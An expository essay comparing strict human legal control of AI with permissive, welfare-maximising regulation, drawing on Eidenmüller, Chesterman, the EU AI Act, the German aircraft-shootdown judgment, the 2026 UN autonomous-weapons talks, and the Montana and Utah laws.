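# Strict human legal control of AI or freedom for uses that maximise utility: how societies weigh the two

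## What is being weighed

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software and machines that do tasks for which people would use judgement. Governments regulate it in two broadly opposed ways. Under strict control, people may use AI only in ways the law allows in advance, through bans, licences or compulsory human oversight. Under a permissive regime, the law allows a use of AI unless someone shows that it does more harm than good, and courts and regulators deal with any harm afterwards. Strict control can keep people from using AI that would help them, while a permissive regime can allow AI that injures people or that many think should not exist, however useful it is.

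If a self-driving car causes slightly fewer accidents than a human driver, lawmakers can allow it, restrict it, forbid it, or even require it by taking human drivers off the road. Horst Eidenmüller, a professor of commercial law at Oxford, set out this choice in Oxford Law Blogs' *Law and Autonomous Systems Series* (2018). He noted that scholars and practitioners were debating whether such cars should be 10%, 90% or even 99.9% safer than human drivers before they could use the roads. If human drivers in some country killed 1,000 people a year, replacing them all with machines that just met the 10% standard would still leave 900 deaths a year. At 90% there would be 100 deaths, and at 99.9% there would be one.

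An accident count, however, gives no reason to require that a machine be more than slightly safer than human drivers. If it is safer at all, the simplest argument for letting it drive is also an argument for banning people from driving, which is one reason why few people rest their case on accident counts alone.

### The range of legal instruments

Lawmakers have several tools between banning a machine and ignoring it, listed below from strictest to loosest. Some of the examples come from *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy* (2019), in which Simon Chesterman, a Singapore law professor, surveyed how different countries treat machines that act without further human input. Others come from the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI.

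1. A ban. Nobody may use AI for the purpose in question. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibited practices, among them social scoring and the use of AI to read the emotions of employees at work.
2. A licence. A public body must give permission first. In 2018 California's Department of Motor Vehicles began to take applications for permits to test cars with no driver inside.
3. Compulsory human oversight. A person must watch the system, approve its decisions or be able to override it. Germany's road traffic law, as amended in 2017, lets a car drive itself only if the driver stays alert and can take the wheel back.
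4. A safety standard. The maker must reach a set level of testing or performance. AI systems that diagnose disease must meet requirements that include rigorous testing to gain access to the EU market, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* page.
5. A time-limited exemption. Regulators lift some of the usual rules for a supervised trial, often called a regulatory sandbox. Some governments have set aside areas where companies can try out self-driving cars in this way.
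6. Liability after the fact. Anyone may sell the product, but whoever is responsible for it pays for the damage it does. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, software counts as a product, so a person whom a defective AI program injures can claim compensation from its manufacturer.
7. No special rule. Only the general law applies. Europeans can use spam filters and AI-powered games freely under the AI Act.

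Strict control consists of bans, licences and compulsory oversight. A permissive regime relies on liability after the fact or has no special rules. Safety standards can fit either approach. A standard works much like a licence if makers must prove they meet it before selling anything, but it leaves them free to sell at their own risk if courts only consult it after an accident. An exemption creates a permissive regime within a strict one until a set date.

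### Before the harm or after it

A ban or licensing requirement applies before anyone is hurt, so it stops harmless uses along with harmful ones. Liability applies after someone has been hurt, and it works only if the victim can show what happened and the defendant can pay.

In 1980, David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Governments can control a technology early in its life, but they then know too little about its harmful effects to justify slowing it down. By the time they know enough, control has become expensive and slow. *From Ethics to Law* (Chesterman, 2023) illustrates the dilemma with the motor car. A British Royal Commission examined the dangers of cars in 1906 and thought the main one was the dust they threw up, whereas transport now produces about a quarter of the world's energy-related carbon dioxide emissions. Rather than rely mainly on prediction,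 Collingridge favoured keeping decisions about technology flexible or reversible, so that a society could change course once it had learned more.

The precautionary principle, one response to this ignorance, holds that serious possible harm justifies restriction before anyone has proved the harm. Under the best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Some laws go further and reverse the burden of proof, so that whoever wants to carry on an activity must prove it safe.

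Critics find the weak version of the precautionary principle trivial, since hardly anyone thinks a government must wait for certainty before acting. They find the strong version self-defeating, because precautions also do harm. For example, a rule that delays a safer car leaves people in the more dangerous one. Chesterman accepts much of this criticism but would still apply the principle where both the nature and the probability of a harm are truly unknown. He thinks people invoke it too often. The exact failure rate of a self-driving car may be uncertain, but everybody knows what a car crash is, and regulators can compare the new danger with the existing one. Of the usual AI examples, he thinks the principle properly fits only the possibility that a general AI, able to do any intellectual task, could turn on its makers.

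Where regulators can estimate the odds, they can also use cost-benefit analysis. They add up the expected gains and losses of a rule, usually in money, and adopt the rule if the gains are larger. "Expected" means that each outcome is weighted by its probability, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing €10 million counts as a loss of €10,000. *Risk levels*, a guide from the German network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the EU's AI Act likewise defines risk by combining the probability of harm with its severity.

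Cost-benefit analysis can support a ban as well as permission, if the expected losses are large enough. The precautionary principle also allows some weighing of costs, since the Rio text refers to "cost-effective" measures. The two methods differ on what to do when the numbers are missing and on who has to supply them.

### Utility, and limits on it

Utility measures how well off people are, in a way that lets gains and losses to different people be added into one total. Utilitarians hold that the right action is the one that maximises this total. Welfarism is the broader view that people should judge a policy only by its effects on well-being, which may include how that well-being is distributed.

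Measuring utility is hard even for something as familiar as a car. Eidenmüller, in the Oxford Law Blogs post, gives the example of the pleasure of driving. Only humans feel it, driverless traffic all around might spoil it, and nobody knows how much it should weigh against fewer accidents. He argues that until someone puts a figure on it, a utilitarian calculation can't give a definite answer about how safe driverless cars must be. Economists who study law do get an answer, because they count only the benefits and costs they can express in money and leave out the rest.

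The deeper objection is that maximising utility can conflict with people's rights. Most legal systems give people some protections that hold even when breaking them would raise total utility. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin called such rights "trumps", meaning that an individual can invoke them against the wishes of a majority. Under laws against discrimination, for example, an employer may not reject applicants for their race or sex even if doing so would be efficient by some measure, and the same rule applies when software makes the decision.

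A limit of this sort on the pursuit of welfare is a humanistic constraint, which rests on human rights, dignity or the difference between humans and machines. Eidenmüller defends such constraints in Oxford Law Blogs' *How Shall We Regulate Autonomous Machines?*. He says their strictness varies with what he calls a society's deep normative structure, the shared value judgements that shape its law.

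Whether someone reasons from utility or from rights does not determine which legal instrument they favour. People who reason from utility tend to favour permissive rules and people who reason from rights tend to favour strict ones, but there are many exceptions. A welfarist can want to require a licence for a machine that might kill thousands, and a believer in rights can oppose a ban because it takes away somebody's liberty.

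### Chesterman's three problems

Calculating utility can settle more about some uses of AI than about others. Chesterman sorts the legal problems AI raises into three kinds: managing risk, acts that machines perhaps should not perform at all, and public power handed to algorithms.

Chesterman uses self-driving cars as his example of managing risk. In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, the first pedestrian death caused by a self-driving car. The software determined 1.3 seconds before impact that the car needed to brake hard, but emergency braking was disabled to reduce the potential for erratic driving. The risk of such crashes is weighed against the deaths on the world's roads each year, which the World Health Organization estimated at the time to be 1.35 million and which mostly result from driver error.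 Both sides of the comparison are measured in deaths and injuries, so better evidence can in principle settle how strict the rule should be. Chesterman places most private uses of AI in this category, from medical devices to household gadgets, and thinks existing rules on compensation, with compulsory insurance, can handle them after some adaptation.

Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, raise the question of which acts a machine should never perform. Chesterman grants that such weapons may one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. On a calculation of utility, that would count heavily in their favour. Opponents reject the calculation because they hold that a human being must take responsibility for a decision to kill, so evidence of fewer civilian deaths would not answer their objection. They still have to say how much a machine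 may do before the decision is no longer a human one. If a machine has scanned the ground, identified the target and proposed the angle of attack, the person who approves the strike may contribute very little. Chesterman would keep the prohibition and make sure that this person knows they will be held responsible for the result.

When governments automate decisions, the worry is legitimacy, meaning whether citizens have reason to accept a decision as properly made. Australia's "Robo-debt" programme, which began in 2015, calculated welfare overpayments automatically and wrongly sent debt notices to around one person in five. Better software might have prevented those errors, but Chesterman argues that correctness is not enough, because the legitimacy of such public decisions depends on citizens being able to hold somebody to account for them.

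In an English tax case from 2018, a taxpayer charged with filing late objected that a computer had generated the notice sent to him, with no signature and no name. His objection did not depend on any error in the notice. The judge read the statute's phrase "an officer of the Board" to mean a human official. Here, unlike with weapons, the state can compromise by using the machine but letting the people affected take their case to a human being. European data protection law gives people a similar right against some fully automated decisions.

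In Chesterman's terms, managing risk calls for cost-benefit analysis, forbidden acts call for an ethics of duty, and public power calls for political theory. These categories are useful, but people can disagree about which one a technology belongs in. Chesterman treats self-driving cars as a matter of risk. Eidenmüller, in the Oxford Law Blogs post, finds it debatable whether cost-benefit analysis suits them, since the cars collect personal data and may restrict people who want to decide for themselves how to drive. If he is right to worry, accident statistics alone cannot settle the question.

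### Most regimes are mixed

Hardly any country applies one instrument to all AI. Drawing on earlier research into regulation, Chesterman argues in *From Ethics to Law* that several instruments and several kinds of regulator usually work better than one. The AI Act itself combines approaches. It bans some uses outright, requires testing and human supervision for "high-risk" ones, mainly requires chatbot providers to be open with users, and leaves the rest alone. Product liability applies alongside it.

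The mix of control and freedom also changes over time, and in 2026 a single amending law loosened European control over some uses of AI and tightened it over others. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records that the law postponed the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. This was partly because the European standards bodies had twice missed their deadlines for the technical standards that companies were meant to follow. The law also added a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI that generates sexual images of people without their consent.

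Regulation in the United States is uneven in the opposite way. Chesterman describes the US approach as largely market-based, with light rules for particular sectors, yet in 2019 San Francisco banned its police and other city agencies from using facial recognition.

Much of the argument between the two camps is about how strictly to control a given use. They might well agree about spam filters but disagree about software that sorts job applications. The European Commission lists this software as high-risk, so it will need testing and human supervision before an employer can rely on it. A defender of the permissive regime would let employers use it now and leave discrimination law to deal with unfair rejections.

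## The case for strict human legal control

Supporters of strict control can accept that a machine drives, diagnoses or aims better than a person and still want the law to ban it, or keep a person in charge of it, until it meets conditions that nobody would impose on a human being. Eidenmüller develops this position for civilian machines such as cars and medical devices. Arguments from accountability and dignity extend it to machines that make decisions for the state or kill people in war.

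### Letting machines in

In *Machine Performance and Human Failure* (2018), Eidenmüller argues that a society that regards humans and machines as different in kind can consistently demand more of machines before letting them endanger anyone. His premise is that people have to accept the risks other people bring to a street, such as slow reactions and bad moods, whereas machines are there only because somebody decided to allow them. On this view, a legislature can reasonably require a self-driving car to be ten times safer than a human driver, even if the accident figures support allowing one that is only slightly safer.

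Eidenmüller concludes only that there is "nothing wrong" with such a demand, which leaves other societies free not to make it. In an earlier post, Eidenmüller (2017) contrasted a utilitarian society with one that follows Immanuel Kant, the philosopher who held that nobody may treat a person merely as a means. In the Kantian society, a policy that maximises utility can still be the worse choice. The utilitarian society will tend to give robots a prominent role through its laws. In his 2019 summary for Oxford Law Blogs, Eidenmüller adds that Western legal systems characteristically draw a categorical distinction between humans and machines. A purely welfarist rule would therefore break with existing law.

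Eidenmüller's premise fits walking better than driving. Nobody chooses whether other people exist, but states do choose who may drive, by testing and licensing drivers and taking licences away from dangerous ones. A critic can say that society also admits human drivers by choice, and should hold people and machines to the same threshold. To answer this objection, Eidenmüller has to show that people lose something important when the law stops them driving, whereas a machine loses nothing.

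Eidenmüller also makes a more ambitious argument about what machines are. In a 2017 article, reprinted in *Law by Algorithm* (2021) by Eidenmüller and Gerhard Wagner, he rests the case against treating robots like humans partly on what it means to be human and partly on the claim that machines cannot think. Many people would dispute that claim, but the argument from choice does not need it. People could still decide whether to admit a machine that thinks, though they would owe it some justification if it had interests of its own.

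### Rights as trumps

Eidenmüller takes the idea of rights as "trumps" from Dworkin's *Taking Rights Seriously*. Dworkin allowed that a government might override such a right to prevent a catastrophe or to protect someone else's competing right, but not for an ordinary gain in the general welfare.

Suppose a city wants cameras that identify every passer-by, and expects them to catch a few more thieves. A utilitarian would approve the cameras if the benefit of preventing thefts outweighed the unease of the people filmed. Someone who believes in a right to privacy would reject them even then, unless the city had a far weightier reason, such as finding a kidnapped child. Eidenmüller insists that rights must not depend on their utility, because a right that held only when it raised total utility would add nothing to the utilitarian's calculation.

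He also objects that a welfare total does not show who gains and who loses. The preface to *Law by Algorithm* warns that using these technologies in law could massively increase overall welfare and still benefit only a few. This objection applies to anyone who maximises the unweighted total, but it has less force against welfarists who give extra weight to the worst off.

Rights that override utility are harder to invoke against self-driving cars, because a right has to belong to somebody and protect them from something in particular. Lawmakers could protect privacy by limiting the data that cars collect, and protect drivers' liberty by guaranteeing that people may keep driving. Neither measure requires the cars to be 90% safer. The argument from rights is much stronger where the use of AI is itself the intrusion, as with the cameras.

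### One standard of care, or two

Once self-driving cars are on the road, courts must decide how much care to require of them and of human drivers. Under negligence, a driver pays for an accident only if she took less care than the law requires. Suppose a child runs out ten metres ahead, where a self-driving car can stop in time but even an alert human driver cannot. If courts hold both to the machine's standard, the human driver is negligent even though she did everything a person could. She or her insurer pays, her premiums go up, and the self-driving car becomes the cheaper way to travel.

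Eidenmüller points out that a welfare economist should be pleased with this result, because it replaces less safe conduct with safer conduct. Something similar already happens in medicine, where new technology raises the standard of care that the law expects of doctors. This makes some procedures more expensive, so fewer doctors treat fewer patients but treat them better. Eidenmüller accepts this while the effect on human activity is fairly small. With superhuman machines it would not be, and he fears that people would in effect lose the chance to drive or even to go for a walk.

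He would keep separate standards for humans and machines. He thinks societies probably will, and should, consider relaxing the standard for humans, because an equal one gives machines an advantage in cost and price. He is not similarly lenient towards the machines' owners or makers. He favours strict liability for accidents that self-driving cars cause, and thinks a Kantian and an economist could agree on it.

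A lenient standard for drivers would leave some of the people they injure without compensation. A cyclist hit by a driver who was careful by human standards would get nothing under negligence, even if a machine would have avoided hitting her. A country could require drivers to insure against such injuries regardless of fault. But then people who want to drive would have to pay for the extra risk, and some of the pressure that worries Eidenmüller would return.

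### Somebody has to answer

Stanciuc's headline about the UN weapons talks, *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (2026), summarises the argument from accountability. When a decision badly hurts someone, that person can usually demand an explanation, compensation, and blame or punishment for whoever was at fault. If a machine made the decision, the manufacturer or its insurer can pay compensation. Getting an explanation from the machine is harder, and so is blaming or punishing it, since it cannot feel guilt and has no reason to fear prison.

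One reason the European Commission gives for the AI Act is that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision, so a rejected job applicant or benefit claimant may struggle to learn whether the rejection was unfair. A law against discrimination helps only those who can show that somebody discriminated. The accountability argument therefore supports duties to keep records and to put a named person in charge, even where the system makes fewer mistakes than the staff it replaced.

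The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that there might be nobody to blame for deaths caused by an autonomous weapon. If the weapon really chooses its own targets, neither its programmers nor the commander who sent it out chose them, and nobody can meaningfully punish the machine. Sparrow concluded that using such a weapon would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it.

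The usual reply is that the commander is responsible for deciding to use the weapon, as with artillery, whose shells do not always land where the gunners aim. That is convincing when the commander can roughly foresee what the weapon will do, but blaming the commander is unfair when the weapon's behaviour surprises everybody. So the argument justifies a ban on unpredictable weapons more easily than a ban on all autonomous ones. For example, a commander may still be fully responsible for a ship's defence system that shoots down incoming missiles within a small area.

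### The hijacked aircraft

In a well-known case, German constitutional law did not allow the number of lives saved to decide the outcome. In January 2003 an armed man hijacked a light aircraft, circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. He eventually landed and surrendered. In response to this incident and the attacks of 11 September 2001, parliament passed a law that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down an aircraft if someone was about to use it to kill people and nothing else would stop them.

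Six people brought a constitutional complaint, and the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* struck the provision down on two grounds. The first, a technical one, was that the constitution did not allow the armed forces to use military weapons in disaster relief. The second was that the provision violated human dignity. The court reasoned that the passengers and crew of a hijacked plane are helpless, and that a state that kills them to save others treats them as "mere objects" of its rescue operation.

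The judges rejected several objections to this conclusion. They called it "an entirely preposterous fiction" to suggest that people who board a plane accept the risk of being shot down. They answered the argument that the passengers would die anyway by saying that the constitution protects a life equally however little of it remains. They also doubted that a minister could know the passengers were doomed, because a pilots' association had told them that fighter crews can see very little of what happens inside another plane. The state must protect the people on the ground, but only by means that the constitution allows.

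The court did not object on grounds of dignity to shooting down an unmanned aircraft or one carrying only attackers. Attackers have chosen their actions and can stop at any time, so a state that holds them to the consequences treats them as responsible people. The court limited its ruling to action outside war and did not decide whether someone who shot a plane down despite the ruling would be guilty of a crime.

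The case did not involve AI, but the court's reasoning also applies to it. If a legislature may not authorise a minister to kill innocent passengers because this would save more lives, it can hardly authorise software to do so. A system that could determine with certainty where the plane was heading and who was on board would remove the court's doubts about the facts, but it would still kill the passengers as a means of saving other people.

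### A test on autonomous weapons

Opponents of autonomous weapons hold that no machine should decide to kill a human being, however accurate it is. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long disagreed. He argues that soldiers shoot at civilians out of fear, anger or exhaustion, which robots don't feel. A robot can also hold its fire when it is unsure of a target, because it does not need to protect itself. If Arkin is right, a ban would kill civilians whom the machines would have spared. This objection is not only utilitarian, because those civilians also have a right to life.

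The German judgment is of limited use to opponents of the weapons here, because it does not cover war and it allows a state to kill attackers. Opponents need to argue instead that dignity forbids killing a person through a process in which nobody considered whether to spare them. A soldier can see that an enemy is trying to surrender, or simply refuse to shoot. A machine can follow a rule about surrender, but it cannot take pity on anyone. Supporters of the weapons can answer that a gunner firing at a map reference takes pity on nobody either, so the opponents' claim has to rest on the fact that a person chose that target and could have chosen otherwise.

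Evidence about accuracy would settle whether autonomous weapons kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, but there is little of it. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) cites activists who say that drones able to strike independently have been used in a few conflicts but not widely deployed. Someone who objects to these weapons on grounds of dignity, regardless of the evidence, has to accept that a ban might lead to more civilian deaths.

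The International Committee of the Red Cross takes a middle position. Since 2021 it has recommended banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and limiting where and when armed forces may use the rest, and against what targets. Its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, called for a legally binding instrument in August 2026 (*UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, The Irish Times, 2026). The proposal fits the arguments from accountability and dignity fairly closely. Accountability rules out unpredictable weapons, dignity rules out those that target people, and neither gives much reason to ban a machine that shoots at missiles.

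### The UN talks in late 2026

Governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons for more than a decade, mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member countries that restricts particular kinds of weapon. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to start by the end of 2026. In September nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines these weapons. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the agreement as a first step towards treaty talks.

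A proposal to negotiate rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability failed in Geneva on 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had put it forward. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording narrowed over the last two days, although a clear majority had backed talks on a binding protocol. By about two o'clock on the final morning, the draft referred to negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected, and an hour and a half later the draft used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

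The countries agreed to draw up this instrument by 2028 but did not settle whether it will be legally binding. They decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. Løvold's publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, but ABC News gives a similar account of the result. Stanciuc blames Russia for the result, while CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) points to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States.

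Many countries support some kind of rule on autonomous weapons. *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, reports a vote count from the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. The deadlock in Geneva is therefore poor evidence about the merits of a ban, though it does show that the countries most able to build the weapons can avoid being bound by one.

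### Strict control in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act writes into law much of what advocates of strict control argue for in civilian uses of AI. It does not apply to systems that armed forces use exclusively for military purposes.

Its bans come closest to Dworkin's trumps. Besides social scoring, emotion recognition at work and sexual images made without consent, the list on the European Commission's page covers:

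- harmful manipulation and deception
- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
- predicting whether an individual will commit a crime
- building facial recognition databases by scraping the internet or CCTV
- using biometric data to deduce certain protected characteristics
- real-time biometric identification by police in public places

A company cannot escape a ban by showing that its product does more good than harm, but several of the bans have exceptions. The Act as adopted in 2024 allows police to identify faces in real time to look for a kidnapping victim, prevent an imminent threat to life or find a suspect in certain serious crimes. They normally need permission from a court or an independent authority first. The Act also allows employers to use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons. The drafters evidently thought a strong enough reason could override the right,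 much as Dworkin did.

High-risk uses are legal on conditions. They include safety components in transport, software in robot-assisted surgery, exam scoring and credit scoring, as well as the sorting of job applications. The main duties, which the 2026 amendment postponed, fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops the system or has it developed and puts it on the market. A provider must:

- look for risks and reduce them throughout the system's life
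- use training data of suitable quality
- write technical documentation and clear instructions
- build in automatic record-keeping
- reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

The organisations that use these systems also have duties. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Public bodies and some private firms must assess the likely effect on fundamental rights before they use a system. People seriously affected by a decision can, in many cases, ask for an explanation of the part the system played in it. These rules address the accountability problem because they provide records and a person to question.

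Article 14 deals with human oversight. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. The purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

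1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves oddly
2. stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
3. interpret the output correctly
4. decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
5. interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

Remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, has a stricter rule. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate, and a false match can do the most damage in those settings.

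For other high-risk systems, Article 14 does not require a person to approve every decision. A bank can let software refuse a thousand loans in a morning as long as a trained employee could step in. Opponents of autonomous weapons want much stricter control, with a person making each decision to kill. Article 14 also rests on the assumption that a person who can intervene will do so at the right moments, which experiments can test.

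### The cost in lives

Critics object that strict rules cause deaths. Suppose human drivers in some country kill 1,000 people a year. If the country could replace them with self-driving cars that are 10% safer but waits for ones that are 90% safer, 100 more people die each year it waits.

Eidenmüller does not deny that people may die, but he argues that the law should make room for human weakness and that a society can reasonably accept its members' worse driving as part of living among people. He also fears a slippery slope. He writes on Oxford Law Blogs that welfarist reasoning tends to be taken to extremes, past the limits that rights and dignity set. The argument for allowing slightly safer self-driving cars today would later justify taking human drivers off the road. But a legislature could prevent this by allowing the safer cars and passing a law that protects the right to drive at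 the same time.

The German judgment supports a firmer reply. The state must protect life and has wide discretion over how to do so, but it may not use certain ways of saving lives. This argument works well against a weapon or surveillance system that wrongs somebody each time the state uses it, but less well against a car. The state would have killed the passengers on the hijacked plane, whereas letting a machine brake for a pedestrian does not violate her dignity.

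The judgment also contains an argument for the critics. The Federal Constitutional Court accepted that the state's discretion can, in special cases, narrow to a single option when nothing else would effectively protect life. The court was not considering road safety, and a slightly safer car would hardly count as such a case. But if cars that prevent nine deaths in ten were ready for sale, a government would need a better reason to keep them off the road than that a machine drives them.

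## The case for permitting whatever raises welfare

Welfarists would permit any use of AI that raises welfare. They doubt there is a better reason to permit one, since someone hurt in a crash takes no comfort from knowing that a human was driving. They support this simple rule with a general argument that only well-being should count.

### The admission rule

The rule is to allow a machine as soon as it is expected to do less harm than the people it replaces. Oxford Law Blogs illustrates this with self-driving cars, and it also applies to medicine. Suppose a region's doctors miss 200 fractures a year on X-rays, software would miss 190, and each missed fracture costs the patient €5,000 in pain and lost work. The software would prevent €50,000 of harm a year, so the region should use it unless it costs more than €50,000 a year above what the doctors cost.

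An AI system should be compared with what people would otherwise get, which may be worse than a good doctor. If patients in a remote valley have nobody to read their X-rays, software that misses twice as many fractures as a doctor could still help them. A regulator who insisted on a doctor's accuracy would leave their X-rays unread. So a welfarist may permit a system that performs worse than a professional, as long as it does not replace the professional.

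Where machines perform better than humans, the same comparison supports restricting the humans, which is the slippery slope Eidenmüller fears. A welfarist can accept a ban on human drivers if the gain is large enough. States already limit drivers' freedom for other people's safety by banning drunk driving. But a sober driver would lose more from a ban than a drunk driver does, and that loss is harder to measure than accidents.

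### How a principle can hurt everyone

In *Fairness versus Welfare* (2003), Harvard law and economics professors Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argue that governments should judge policies only by their effects on people's well-being. They would give no independent weight to notions of fairness, except many that concern distribution. A rule that humans must make certain decisions regardless of the results is the kind of notion they reject.

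Their main argument relies on the Pareto principle, which holds that one policy is better than another if everyone is better off under it. Kaplow and Shavell (1999) argue in *The Conflict Between Notions of Fairness and the Pareto Principle* that anyone who gives weight to fairness will sometimes have to prefer a rule that makes everyone worse off. They offered a general proof in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* (2001).

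An example shows how the proof works. A town of 1,000 people must choose whether a person or software dispatches its ambulances. Each resident's well-being can be measured in points, which account for any unease about dealing with a machine.

1. At first, both options give every resident 50 points, or 50,000 in total.
2. A council member believes that a person should make such decisions, and adds 20 points to the human option for that reason alone. Her score for it is 50,020.
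3. The software improves slightly, so that every resident would have 50.01 points with it, or 50,010 in total.
4. She still prefers the human dispatcher, by 50,020 to 50,010, although every resident would be better off with the software.

The same result follows if she adds a bonus of only 2 points and the improvement is 0.001 points per resident. The general method is to find two situations that leave each person equally well off but that the principle ranks differently, and then to make everyone very slightly better off in the lower-ranked one. The proof assumes that a small enough improvement will not reverse the ranking.

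The council member could reject that assumption and say that her principle counts only when people's interests conflict. She would then drop the bonus whenever every resident gains from the software, and would never choose something worse for everyone. But her principle would, oddly, be worth 20 points if a single resident gained nothing from the software and no points if that resident gained a thousandth of a point.

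Others reject the Pareto principle itself. The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1970 that it can conflict with even a minimal amount of personal liberty, because people may have preferences about what others do in private. He concluded that the principle is unacceptable as a universal rule.

Rights conflict less with welfare if their holders can waive them, since people who would all gain from a policy can agree to it. The right to dignity in the German aircraft case could not be waived. Before anyone boards a plane, a law that lets the air force shoot down hijacked aircraft might lower everyone's risk of dying, because people who fly are sometimes the people on the ground. A welfarist could therefore say that the court made everyone worse off in expectation. The court, however, considered the passengers on the day of a hijacking. Kaplow and Shavell's proof does not settle whether to judge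 the law from that point or from before anyone boards.

The Pareto principle also has limited practical use, because few policies benefit everyone. Self-driving lorries may make goods cheaper and roads safer, but they put lorry drivers out of work. When some people gain and others lose, the principle doesn't apply, and a welfarist has to find a way to add up the gains and losses.

### Permission as the default

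Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, wants the law to allow new technologies without waiting for anyone to do that calculation. In his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), he argues that governments should permit experiments by default, and that anyone who wants to restrict one should have to make a compelling case that it will do serious harm. He expects courts, consumer protection law, education and changing habits to deal with other problems as they appear. He thinks policies built around the worst cases prevent the best ones, since nobody can foresee what an experiment will lead to. His main example is the internet of the 1990s, which the US government largely left alone. He accepts restrictions in advance where the harm is highly likely and immediate, or catastrophic.

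A robotics researcher makes a similar case in the World Economic Forum's *Can we afford to control AI?*, arguing that existing law already covers robots that injure people and that extra rules for AI would favour large companies, which can afford to comply, over start-ups.

The burden of proof matters most when evidence is scarce. A company that sells a diagnostic program may know the program's error rate when critics do not. Under Thierer's default, such a program could stay on sale long after it had started to do more harm than good. A duty to report errors would reduce this problem without requiring anyone to ask permission.

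In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who later ran the White House office that reviews regulations, argued that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. Suppose a health ministry must decide whether to allow software that diagnoses strokes. If it says yes, the software may miss strokes that a doctor would have caught. If it says no, patients may die waiting for a doctor. If it allows the software but has a doctor check every result, other patients lose that doctor's time. Each choice might cause serious harm, so a ministry that followed the principle consistently could not choose any of them.

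Sunstein thinks people find the principle helpful only because they overlook some of the risks. They judge a danger more likely when they can easily recall an example, and they mind losing what they have more than missing a gain of the same size. For example, people can read about a pedestrian killed by a self-driving car, but they can't identify those who would have lived if the cars had arrived sooner.

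Defenders of precaution can reply that it applies only to new activities, so the status quo needs no permission. This removes the contradiction, but they then have to explain why deaths under the status quo should count for less. Sunstein keeps a version of precaution for catastrophes. His objection supports weighing the risks on both sides, which is why he favours cost-benefit analysis. It does not support Thierer's default, since permitting something by default also carries risks.

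### Montana's right to compute

Montana has written something like Thierer's default into law. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) covers restrictions on the private ownership or use of "computational resources" for lawful purposes, which include hardware, software and machine learning. Any such restriction that infringes people's rights to property and free expression must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* explains that this standard is strict scrutiny, the most demanding test American courts apply to a law.

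The Act defines a compelling interest as one of the highest order that the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means. Its examples include protecting people from fraud, harmful deepfakes and nuisances from data centres. The Act binds state and local government but does not affect federal law.

Montana legislators also weakened a safety rule before passing the bill. An earlier draft required anyone who let AI control critical infrastructure to be able to switch the AI off. The final version instead requires a reasonable risk management policy, which the operator may write after deploying the system.

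This permissive regime rests on rights rather than welfare. Suppose a Montana city wants landlords to test their tenant-screening software every year for racial bias, at a cost of $1 million, and expects $3 million in benefits. A welfarist would approve. Under the Act, if a court found that the requirement infringed the landlords' rights, the city would have to prove that its interest was compelling and that no less restrictive measure would serve it. The right to compute works like one of Dworkin's trumps, but it protects computer owners from the majority, whereas Eidenmüller wants rights to protect people from machines.

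### Utah's exemptions

Utah comes closer to weighing gains against losses. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend particular rules for a company whose product does not fit existing law. The office's director, Zach Boyd, says in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that these exemptions last one to three years. In January 2026 the state let Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions, which the law otherwise reserves for licensed professionals. According to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*, earlier exemptions went to ElizaChat, for a mental health app that schools can offer teenagers, and Dentacor, which helps diagnose dental conditions.

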